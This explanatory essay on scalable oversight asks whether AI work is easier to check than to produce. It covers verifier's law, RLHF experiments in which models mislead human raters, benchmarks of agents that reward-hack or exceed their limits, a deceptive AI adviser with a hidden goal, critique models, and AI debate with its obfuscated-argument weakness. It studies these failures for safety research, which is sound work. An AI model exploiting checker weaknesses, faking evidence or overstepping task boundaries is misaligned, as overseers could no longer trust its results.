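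Security supports Wentworth, because an attacker needs only one weakness that the checker did not think to look for. But some programs are much easier to specify than to write. To specify a sorting program, for instance, one only has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, in sorted order. The history of DNA supports both sides. Franklin knew to ask about the water in Watson and Crick's first model because she had measured it in DNA, but she needed less knowledge to reject that model than to find the right one.

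Wentworth guessed that Christiano believes checking is generally "easy", and that this explains most of their disagreements about AI. Christiano did not reply, but others rejected the description. One commenter said Christiano considers hiring difficult because it is hard to verify whether someone is good at their job. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that he and Christiano claim only that checking is easier than producing. A refrigerator with hidden flaws is evidence against this only if its owner could build a better one more easily than notice the flaws.

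Wentworth answered that a system has to be safe in every respect that matters. If survival depends on even one property that people can't check, such as whether an AI is strategically deceiving them, checking all the others does not make it safe to delegate the work. He added that people can already delegate whatever is easy to check, so the hard-to-check properties become the main obstacle.

Shah thinks the case for delegating alignment research to AI does not depend much on whether research is easier to check than to do. Suppose people have an AI twice as smart as they are and need to align one that is four times as smart. If the first AI is aligned, its help improves their chances. If it isn't, they have already failed, and more research by humans alone would probably not change much. But if people discovered that the first AI was not aligned, they could stop using it and delay building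 the second, so their ability to detect misalignment still matters a great deal.

### Leike's proposal and Dai's worry

In 2022, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed aiming first for an AI system that does alignment research as well as people do, which could then help align more powerful systems. He called this a minimal viable product for alignment, after the business term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. The system would not need to be superhuman. People would evaluate its proposals, which Leike expected to be easier than writing them.

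Leike argued that if evaluating research were no easier than doing it, people would be in serious trouble anyway, because a human researcher who found a good solution would struggle to convince anyone else that it was worth implementing. A commenter replied that people judge a colleague's proposal partly by trusting the colleague, and that they expect honest mistakes but not a proposal selected for how secure it looks.

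Leike separated a strong version of his claim from a weak one. In the strong version, people working alone would never accept a bad proposal. They could reject some good ones, since the AI could produce more. Training on human ratings would then be enough to build the first useful system. Leike thought this version was probably false, but he was optimistic about the weak version, in which people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them.

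Another participant used invented numbers to explain what the system would have to do. Suppose that 2²⁰⁰ possible documents look like promising alignment proposals to a human reviewer, and that 2¹⁰⁰ of them would work. A system that picked one of these documents at random would have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of picking one that works, which is less than 1 in 10³⁰. Selecting more strongly for documents that look promising would not help. Something else about the system has to steer it towards the truth, as a conscientious researcher's habits do.

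Wentworth made a similar argument. Christiano objected that it would apply equally to proposals written by people. It also seemed to imply that getting better at evaluation hardly helps until the evaluator is almost perfect, which he found obviously wrong. Wentworth agreed that this was a central point of disagreement between them. Christiano's objection is good, because a producer who reasons carefully does not pick at random. But the calculation still shows that the producer's quality matters as well as the checker's skill.

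Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, had the opposite worry to Leike's. He thought it would be too easy to convince people that a proposal was worth implementing, because they readily accept informal arguments with hidden flaws. He thought formal proofs would not help much, since people would still rely on informal arguments that the formal concepts match what they care about. He also asked how people would know when it was safe to stop looking for flaws and run the system, even if they learned to distrust their judgement and kept looking.

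Dai cited the history of philosophy and of cryptography as evidence. Christiano thought cryptography supported his own side, since recognising a good cipher, or a good attack on one, is easier than inventing it. Dai replied by pointing to AES, a cipher used worldwide. He estimated that designing it took perhaps a tenth of the time people had spent learning to recognise good ciphers, including the time spent discovering the kinds of attack a cipher must resist. Nobody can yet prove that AES is secure.

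Cryptography seems to support each side on a different question. As Christiano says, a working attack is easy to confirm. It is much harder to confirm that no attack exists, or that a program has no flaws, and someone deciding whether to run a powerful AI needs to know something more like this.

### Experiments, proofs and conceptual work

These arguments use examples from very different fields. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to explain why work in some fields is easier to check than in others. He thinks the sciences owe most of their success to experiment, which tests ideas against evidence that does not depend on anyone's opinion, and to formal methods such as mathematical proof. People have a fairly good record of judging whether mathematics is correct, even without a proof assistant.

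Fields with fewer of these supports are harder to evaluate. Neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain. Economists often can't run controlled experiments, so they fit theories to whatever data they have. Theoretical physicists struggle to settle debates about ideas that make no testable predictions, although mathematics can rule out some of those ideas. Tasks with a single number to improve, such as how accurately a language model predicts the next word, are the easiest to evaluate.

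Carlsmith uses the term "conceptual research" for work that people can't test with experiments or formal methods at the time they need to judge it. They have to judge it by thinking and arguing, and nobody shows them the answer afterwards. His main examples are philosophy, forecasting the distant future and some political debates, where disagreements last much longer than in the experimental sciences.

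Alignment research includes both kinds. Researchers can measure how often a model cheats on a task or flatters its users, and test whether a new training method makes this rarer. They can't yet test by experiment whether a list of the ways a superhuman AI might fail is complete. Carlsmith therefore recommends automating the experimental part first and using it to improve the methods for evaluating the rest. He is cautiously optimistic that a system like the one Leike proposed will not require major conceptual advances. He also expects commercial pressure to help, because companies that want AI to do biology or devise business strategies need good ways to evaluate that work too.

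Leike's proposal therefore looks strongest for experimental alignment research, while Dai's worry applies most to conceptual research. The boundary between the two can shift. Carlsmith notes that researchers can now test some ideas about deceptive AI that were once purely theoretical.

One critic objected that ordinary science also needs conceptual judgement, for instance to decide whether an experiment measures what it is meant to. Suppose a scientist asks an AI whether a paper is missing a key idea. The scientist can usually check any idea the AI names, but can't confirm an answer that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thought that people automating other sciences would face the same problem, so the problem gave no special reason for pessimism about alignment. That is a fair reply about relative difficulty, but mistakes in other sciences usually do less harm.

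### Verifier's law

The ease of checking also affects which abilities AI systems acquire. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that make a task suitable:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. A checker can verify a solution in seconds.
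3. Checkers can verify many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing them.

The reason is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model's successful attempts at a task. A fast check allows more attempts, and an accurate one makes each attempt more informative. Wei's main example is Google's AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One problem was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can measure any proposed arrangement immediately, so this problem has all five properties. Wei predicted that AI would solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

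The mathematical results of 2026 fit this pattern, because a proof assistant checks proofs objectively and can check many at once. Philosophy fits it less well, because nobody has a quick test for good philosophy, yet Carlsmith judged in 2025 that leading models were already better at it than most smart undergraduates. Some of what models learn evidently carries over to tasks that are hard to check. The law is also hard to refute, since its supporters can say that any unsolved problem might have no solution.

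Another of Wei's examples shows that the difficulty of checking a result depends on the specification. He writes that a team of engineers may need years to build a website like Instagram, but that anyone can quickly verify whether it works properly. A visitor can see whether photographs load, but not whether the site protects people's passwords, which Wentworth could not determine about his contractor's code. If developers train an AI only on checks of what visitors can see, they have little reason to expect it to do well on security.

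### When checking costs more than proposing

Wei also gives examples in which checking has little or no advantage. The table compares them with Sudoku, where checking is far easier than solving:

| Task | Work needed to propose an answer | Work needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Trying many combinations | A quick look at each row, column and box |
| Adding two 900-digit numbers | One long addition | About the same |
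| Some data-processing programs | Writing the code | About as long, to follow someone else's code |
| An essay full of factual claims | Writing the essay | Possibly longer, to look up every claim |
| A new diet | One sentence | Years of observation |

Testing a diet of only bison and broccoli would take years. If 5 per cent of people on an ordinary diet had a heart attack within five years, and the new diet reduced this to 4.5 per cent, researchers would need about 28,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. They would also have to follow those people for five years, and faster computers would not shorten that. Nutrition therefore counts against Christiano's generalisation that research is easier to check than to do, as do other fields in which ideas are easy to come up with and effects take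 years to appear.

People can sometimes make checking easier by doing work in advance. Wei mentions answer keys for mathematics competitions and sets of test cases for programs. Similarly, once Galle had Bremiker's star chart, he needed only an hour or so to find Neptune. A checker can also ask for an answer that is easier to judge. In reply to Wentworth's earlier post, someone imagined asking for a pile of sand six inches tall and receiving one so close to six inches that only a very precise instrument could show whether it was tall enough. The customer can ask for a taller pile instead. This works for sand because a taller pile is easy to make, but nobody knows how to ask for a diet whose benefits will be obvious within a week.

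### More results than people can check

Even if Christiano is right that research in every field is easier to check than to do, people could still fall behind on checking it. Suppose checking a piece of research takes a tenth as long as doing it, so one checker can keep up with ten researchers. If AI systems produce as much as a thousand researchers, keeping up takes a hundred full-time checkers. If their output then doubles while the number of checkers stays the same, half of it goes unchecked.

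Mathematicians met this problem in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 papers on one day, 432 of them without Lean code. At two weeks per paper, one specialist would need nearly 17 years to check those 432. Lean automates most of the checking for the other 290, but somebody still has to read each formal statement.

Carlsmith suggests that human checking need not delay research, because AI systems could keep working while people evaluated the results and intervened only if they found a problem. This is reasonable when mistakes are easy to undo, as when OpenAI retracted three papers over a sign error. It is riskier when later results depend on earlier ones. If each of twenty successive results has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all twenty are right is about 67 per cent. If a company has already released an AI system because of a mistaken safety result, people may find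 the mistake too late.

Checkers could instead reject any work that comes without a proof or another quick way to check it. They would lose some good work, but, as Leike noted, an AI can produce more. However, this rule would exclude almost all conceptual research.

The remaining option is to check a random sample. If people examine 300 results and find no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the collection are wrong. That helps someone decide whether the collection is worth reading. But if there is one dangerous error among 10,000 results, a sample of 300 has only a 3 per cent chance of including it.

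## Results produced to satisfy the checker

The wrong results in the historical cases were mostly honest mistakes. Kempe did not choose his argument to hide a flaw from readers, and Neptune's position did not depend on how Galle would search for it. Crystallographic refinement is closer to the problem with AI, because the program adjusts a model to lower its R factor, which is why Brünger left some of the diffraction spots out of the refinement. Developers who train an AI system on a checker's approval do something similar on a far larger scale, because they reinforce whatever the checker accepts, including wrong results.

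### How a good checker can accept mostly wrong results

Even without any such training, a checker that is usually right can accept mostly wrong results. Suppose a producer submits 10,000 answers, of which 1 per cent are correct, and the checker accepts 95 per cent of the correct answers and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. It then accepts 95 correct answers and 495 wrong ones, so only about 16 per cent of the accepted answers are correct. If the checker accepted just 0.1 per cent of the wrong answers, about 10 would get through, and about 91 per cent of the accepted answers would be correct. Accepting every correct answer, but still 5 per cent of the wrong ones, would raise the share only from 16 to 17 per cent.

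The result also depends heavily on how often the producer is right to begin with:

| Share of submitted answers that are correct | Share of accepted answers that are correct, at 5% false acceptance | The same, at 0.1% false acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 16% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 9% |

The producer's attempts are usually correct less often on harder questions, so a checker who did well on easy questions has to accept a much smaller share of the wrong answers to do as well on hard ones.

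The same arithmetic applies to searches for rare faults. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes AI evaluators that look for failures in a company's AI products for schools. At first, 0.6 per cent of the evaluators' flags were right. The team raised that share to 49 per cent by cutting false flags by 99 per cent, and the evaluators still caught every serious failure in a set of test cases.

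Human experts can accept far more than 5 per cent of wrong answers. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors among an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each assessment. The experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct assessments. If every assessment they did not disagree with counts as accepted, checkers like these would accept about 62 wrong answers for every correct one when only 1 per cent of a producer's answers are correct.

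### Training against a fixed checker

A false acceptance rate is an average over the wrong answers a producer gives, and training changes those answers. Suppose the checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer, and developers retrain the model above to give only the answers that the checker accepted, in the same proportions. At 5 per cent false acceptance, the checker accepted about 6 per cent of the original answers. It accepts all of the new ones, although only 16 per cent are correct, so its false acceptance rate is now 100 per cent. The model has improved, but more training of this kind would not help, because the checker accepts its wrong answers as often as its correct ones.

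The sum-check protocol limits the chance of accepting a false claim no matter what the producer does, so training cannot raise that chance above the limit as long as the checker's random numbers stay unpredictable. A rate measured on a sample of ordinary mistakes does not guarantee such a limit.

Choosing among finished answers can have a similar effect to training. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, analyse a producer that makes N attempts and submits the one with the highest score from the checker. If scores and true quality both follow bell curves, and ρ is the correlation between them, then

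expected quality of the chosen attempt = ρ × expected highest score among N attempts

where both are in standard deviations above the average. With a correlation of 0.5, extra attempts bring half the improvement that they would with a perfect checker. Quality still rises with N in this model, only more slowly.

Real checkers can do worse, because the attempts with the highest scores may be the ones they misjudge most. Reddy M and Karmakar showed this with 60 puzzles, each with a hidden program of four steps, such as adding 1 or squaring. A perfect checker ran each attempted program on eight inputs and counted how many outputs matched the hidden program's. A flawed checker predicted this score without running the program, using its length and the steps and pairs of adjacent steps it contained. It had learned from 1,000 scored examples for each puzzle.

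A single attempt got 8 per cent of the outputs right on average. The best of 2,048 attempts, as chosen by the perfect checker, got 83 per cent right. The flawed checker's choices improved up to about 512 attempts, then got worse. At 2,048 they got only 10 per cent right, even though the checker's scores kept rising. With a much larger set of possible programs, quality levelled off instead of falling. Nobody had designed the attempts to fool the checker. In a separate test, with language models judging code, an AI told to persuade the judge did not raise the scores the judge gave. But some honest attempts scored well despite being bad, and selecting for high scores picked them out.

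A formal proof checker is vulnerable in the same way if it has a bug. In May 2025, after a proof-writing model from DeepSeek had found an exploit, users of the proof checker Lean discussed how to prevent more. One of them, GasStationManager (2025), noted in *A more robust RL pipeline* that several such models get their training reward directly from the proof checker, and warned that with enough exploration they will find any flaw in it. A model can do this without intending to cheat, because training reinforces whatever the checker accepts.

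### Experiments with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens when the checkers are people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains models on human ratings.

In the first task, a model answered a two-option question about a passage several thousand words long and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the second task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

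Wen and colleagues compared the evaluators' judgements of models before and after training. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one based on human judgements of similar answers and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot responses. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

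| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models gave hardly any more correct answers after training. On the reading task, they invented quotations and statistics that evaluators found convincing. On the programming task, the wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, which the model had never seen. The tests were evidently predictable. In the sum-check protocol, a dishonest producer could similarly cheat if it could predict the verifier's random numbers.

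Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and found serious faults in the reading task. According to their article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), the training program cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 87 per cent of the questions, and the reward models were not given the passage at all. When the three repeated the original training, the model learned to pick the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

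They then reran one of the two versions of the reading task, the one based on chatbot preferences, with full passages and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, and the model did not learn to exploit the reward model. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They also found milder faults in the programming task, but would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of the effect there.

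In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's group replied that many companies also cut long inputs short, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitated raters who don't have time to read it. The point about raters is reasonable, since people judging expert work often can't consult everything it depends on. But the model lacked the passage too, so it could learn little except how to persuade. The reading experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training on questions a model can answer. It is more relevant to questions beyond both the model and its raters, where training also has little to reward except persuasion.

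Later work gives some support to the general concern. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after a model was trained on ratings, evaluators gave more than 80 per cent of its responses the top score, an increase of 48 per cent. In one set of tests, empty rhetoric, unsupported claims and misleading half-truths also became more common.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge an AI system's answers to problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants mostly could not solve the problems themselves. Each person saw four correct and four wrong answers, and 25 people saw each kind of explanation.

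| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this only in part. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more correct answers than people who saw no explanation, but no more wrong ones. Overall, they judged 60.4 per cent of answers correctly, the same share as people who saw arguments for and against. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap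 of 7 percentage points could easily be due to chance. But every group accepted roughly half of the wrong answers.

### AI agents that pass without doing the task

Automatic checks also sometimes accept wrong results. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, can pass a test without doing what the test is meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which agents cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.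 In one run, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

The table shows some of the results, including several reported by InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
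| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

High rates of cheating are avoidable, since the best models hardly ever cheated in these scenarios. But a low rate reflects only the kinds of cheating Gray Swan looked for. If developers used a similar detector in training, they would also be selecting for cheating that the detector misses.

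Cheating can greatly inflate test results. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the time but passed without cheating only 26.1 per cent of the time, so more than a third of the passes were false acceptances. The strictest warning reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

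Kouremetis notes that NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in only 0.3 per cent of its logs from a cybersecurity benchmark. Differences in models, rules and detection methods may each account for some of the gap. NIST had people confirm each successful case of cheating that it reported, but cautions that its software may have missed others. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also uses a language model to search agents' records for cheating, and treats its figures as lower bounds because the search may miss cases.

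Cheating on harmless tests may also lead to worse behaviour elsewhere. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

### Whether faking good work is easier than doing it

Paul Christiano holds that checking is easier than producing. Critics of this view think checking is the harder task when the producer is deceptive, because hiding one flaw takes less work than searching everywhere for it. Christiano accepts that this makes some things hard to check, such as the security of a program written by someone else.

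He also accepts that fooling a checker who has only a short time is easier than doing good work. But he thinks that in a long evaluation, with well-informed critics looking for holes, doing the work properly soon becomes easier than fooling the checker, though this depends on the kind of work. He thinks people can delegate work to AI without catching every fraud, as long as each fraud has a meaningful chance of being caught. That standard is sensible when people can stop using a system after catching it once, but it is not enough if the first fraud they miss could be disastrous, which is Yudkowsky's concern.

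The experiments fit Christiano's view of short evaluations, since people given three or ten minutes accepted many wrong answers. The best evidence here about longer evaluations is indirect. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll gave the model the full passages, it learned to answer correctly, presumably because that was an easier way to earn reward than inventing evidence. Without the passages, it mostly could not answer correctly. Honest work may therefore be the easier option only when the producer is capable of it, and nobody knows whether the producer will be capable of it on the hardest problems in alignment.

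John Wentworth raised a different difficulty. People can judge a colleague's result partly by how the colleague reached it, because a whole line of thought is harder for a person to fake than a conclusion. But an AI system may think so differently from people that writing a plausible but false account of its thinking is easier for it than reasoning in a way they can follow.

In his other reply, Christiano extends his point about ciphers to flaws in general, which he thinks people can usually recognise once someone points them out. He had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. He thought lay people could soon recognise the tricks after an explanation, and he asked for examples of flaws that would be hard to confirm even then.

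Wentworth answered that people would seldom notice such examples because they are hard to confirm. He pointed instead to the unreliability of juries as a sign that ordinary people often can't tell when one lawyer has correctly identified a flaw in another's argument. Someone objected that jurors may misunderstand or ignore their instructions. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and noted that anyone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in.

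An experiment with deliberately deceptive AI gives each side some support. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made decisions such as whom to hire or where to invest after talking to an AI adviser. When the researchers gave the adviser a hidden goal, usually to steer people towards a worse option, it succeeded 65.4 per cent of the time. When a second, weaker AI privately warned people about possible manipulation, the figure fell to 30.4 per cent. The warnings also made people somewhat less likely to follow good advice from honest advisers. The conversations lasted about ten turns, which is closer to a short evaluation than to the long ones Christiano has in mind.

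People who can recognise flaws must still decide when it is safe to stop looking for them, a question Wei Dai raised. One participant in the discussion described a cycle in which an AI system reports a problem, people fix it and the system reports another. When the reports stop, the work may be sound, or the system may be unable or unwilling to report the remaining problems.

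## Using AI to help people check AI

When an AI system stops reporting problems in its own work, people can ask another system to look for them. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, gives the example of a large program written by a language model. It may contain subtle bugs, which people are not good at finding. But if another model points to a line and supplies an input that makes it fail, a programmer can try the input and look at the line, which is much easier than finding the bug.

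### Critiques

Such a description of a flaw, known as a critique, can show that a program is faulty but not that it is sound.

Leike imagined training AI assistants in stages. People train the first assistant only on tasks they can judge unaided, then use it to judge harder tasks, which lets them train a better assistant, and so on. He acknowledged that the assistants would soon be doing work nobody could evaluate directly, so it would be hard to know when to trust them. A system might also detect that its overseers couldn't evaluate a task and behave differently on it.

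In an early OpenAI experiment, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to criticise summaries of short texts (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). People who saw these critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws than people working alone. The researchers also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could name the flaw. Models were worse at naming flaws, and this gap did not clearly narrow in larger models, so the models may have detected flaws that they did not name.

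In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI could help people find bugs in computer code. Nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a real program, so they paid contractors to plant subtle ones in ChatGPT's answers and describe each one. A critic based on GPT-4 caught many more of these than experienced reviewers, who typically spent about fifty minutes on each answer, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who started from the critic's comments and deleted the ones they disbelieved caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false alarms. However, the contractors could plant only bugs they could think of, so the experiment provides little evidence about flaws that no person would think of.

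### How debate works

A critique may be wrong too, and a reply to it may help people see why. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei turned this into a game called debate:

1. Two equally capable AI systems give different answers to a question.
2. They take turns to argue for their own answers and attack each other's.
3. A judge, who is a person or a weaker AI system, reads the exchange and picks an answer.
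4. In training, the system whose answer the judge picked gets the reward.

Suppose a judge must decide the sum of a column of 1,024 numbers but has time to look up only one of them. Debater A gives a total, and debater B disputes it. A must then give subtotals for the top and bottom halves, and the judge checks that they add up to the total. B chooses a subtotal to dispute, and A splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge looks up. If A's total is wrong, at least one subtotal must also be wrong, so B can dispute a wrong one in every round and win. If the total is right, A can give correct subtotals throughout and win. In either case, the judge does ten small additions and looks up one number.

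Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play as well as possible, a polynomial-time judge can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that interactive proofs also cover. For instance, if one debater claims that a player can force a win at Hex, the two debaters play the game out and the judge sees who wins.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result for debate, unlike IP = PSPACE, also holds when the calculation uses a black box, such as a person's opinion. But it depends on the assumption that one of the two systems argues for the truth.

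### Early debate experiments

A theorem about perfect play does not show how real debaters and judges will behave. Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser is assigned one of two answers to argue for, the wrong one half the time, and the judge can ask questions.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debating team, to argue about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. The judge saw only the arguments and the short passages the debaters quoted, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right more often after debates than after consulting a single adviser, and the debates were about a third shorter. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than a single adviser.

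The researchers found that about half of the judges' mistakes in consultancy came from advisers obscuring the relevant evidence, which better advisers would presumably do more effectively. In debate, nearly half came from the honest debater missing a good argument or piece of evidence, which better debaters should do less often.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested that prediction with AI debaters on similar questions. For the main results, each debater wrote 16 versions of every argument, and another model picked the most persuasive one.

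| Debaters and judges | Judge without help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters, human judges (2023) | – | 74% | 84% |
| AI debaters, human judges (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI debaters, AI judges (2024) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive. The debate result is encouraging because training on a judge's approval favours persuasive answers.

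Because these judges had not read the story, a debater could help just by quoting the right passage. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore included tasks in mathematics, science and logic where AI judges saw everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy, but consultancy is easy to beat because the adviser defends a wrong answer half the time. On these tasks, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone, and the weakest judge did worse with debate than alone.

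Kenton and colleagues also tested letting the stronger model choose which answer to defend. Without an opponent, it convinced judges about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent helped judges catch far more of its mistakes, but they also rejected a few more of its correct answers.

### Debate experiments in 2025 and 2026

Hidden stories are a convenient test, but people judging AI will often start with opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on disputed factual claims. Debate beat consultancy for all five kinds of judge, and human judges were right 70.1 per cent of the time after a debate.

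*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on scientific and technical developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). People chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among people who had a single adviser instead, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

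Guessing between two statements gives 50 per cent accuracy, so a debate could produce about half of the improvement just by shaking people's confidence in a wrong belief and leaving them to guess. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent. That fall could be due to chance.

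*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its version of debate, a model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, then acts as a critic and agrees or disagrees with it. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's performance, on a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

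| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems the proposer can solve | Problems the judge can solve | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

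Models that were better at solving problems were not always useful critics. Qwen3.5-35B solved 13 percentage points more problems than its judge, yet its criticism did not help. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge tested the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. These results come from five pairs of models, which are too few to establish a rule. In all five, further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, and a single critique gave most of the benefit with less computation.

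These experiments use debate to judge finished answers, although Irving and colleagues proposed it as a way to train models. Carro and colleagues describe two training studies from 2026. In one, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. In the other, by Wells and colleagues, training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

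### Obfuscated arguments

In the debate about the column of numbers, B could always work out which subtotal was wrong. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described obfuscated arguments, which can prevent an honest debater from doing this. Such an argument contains an error, but it is so long or tangled that no one can find it.

This could happen with Cole's number. Imagine a debate before he found its factors, in which a dishonest debater argues that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root, which is about 12.1 billion. The debater therefore presents 12,149 steps. The first is that no number from 2 to 1,000,000 divides it, the second is that no number from 1,000,001 to 2,000,000 does, and so on. Only step 194 is false, because its range includes the factor 193,707,721.

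The honest debater has run Lucas's test and knows that the conclusion is wrong, but doesn't know which step to challenge. Splitting the list in half doesn't help, because the debater can't tell which half contains the error. If the debater picks a step at random, the judge will almost certainly find it true. To the judge, the honest debater seems to be rejecting a conclusion without finding fault in any of the steps that lead to it.

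In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proposed a different game, prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks a claim into steps, and the estimator gives each step a probability of being true. The prover must then choose a step and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step. The estimator in the example could give every step a probability of 12,148 in 12,149 and still argue that the conclusion is false. A prover who doesn't know where the factor is can't pick out a step with a badly wrong probability, so a long list no longer helps the prover.

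*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) summarises the resulting guarantee. An honest debater can win with computing power comparable to a dishonest opponent's, but only under assumptions about stability. Roughly, a true claim needs an argument whose conclusion would not change if the probabilities of its steps changed slightly.

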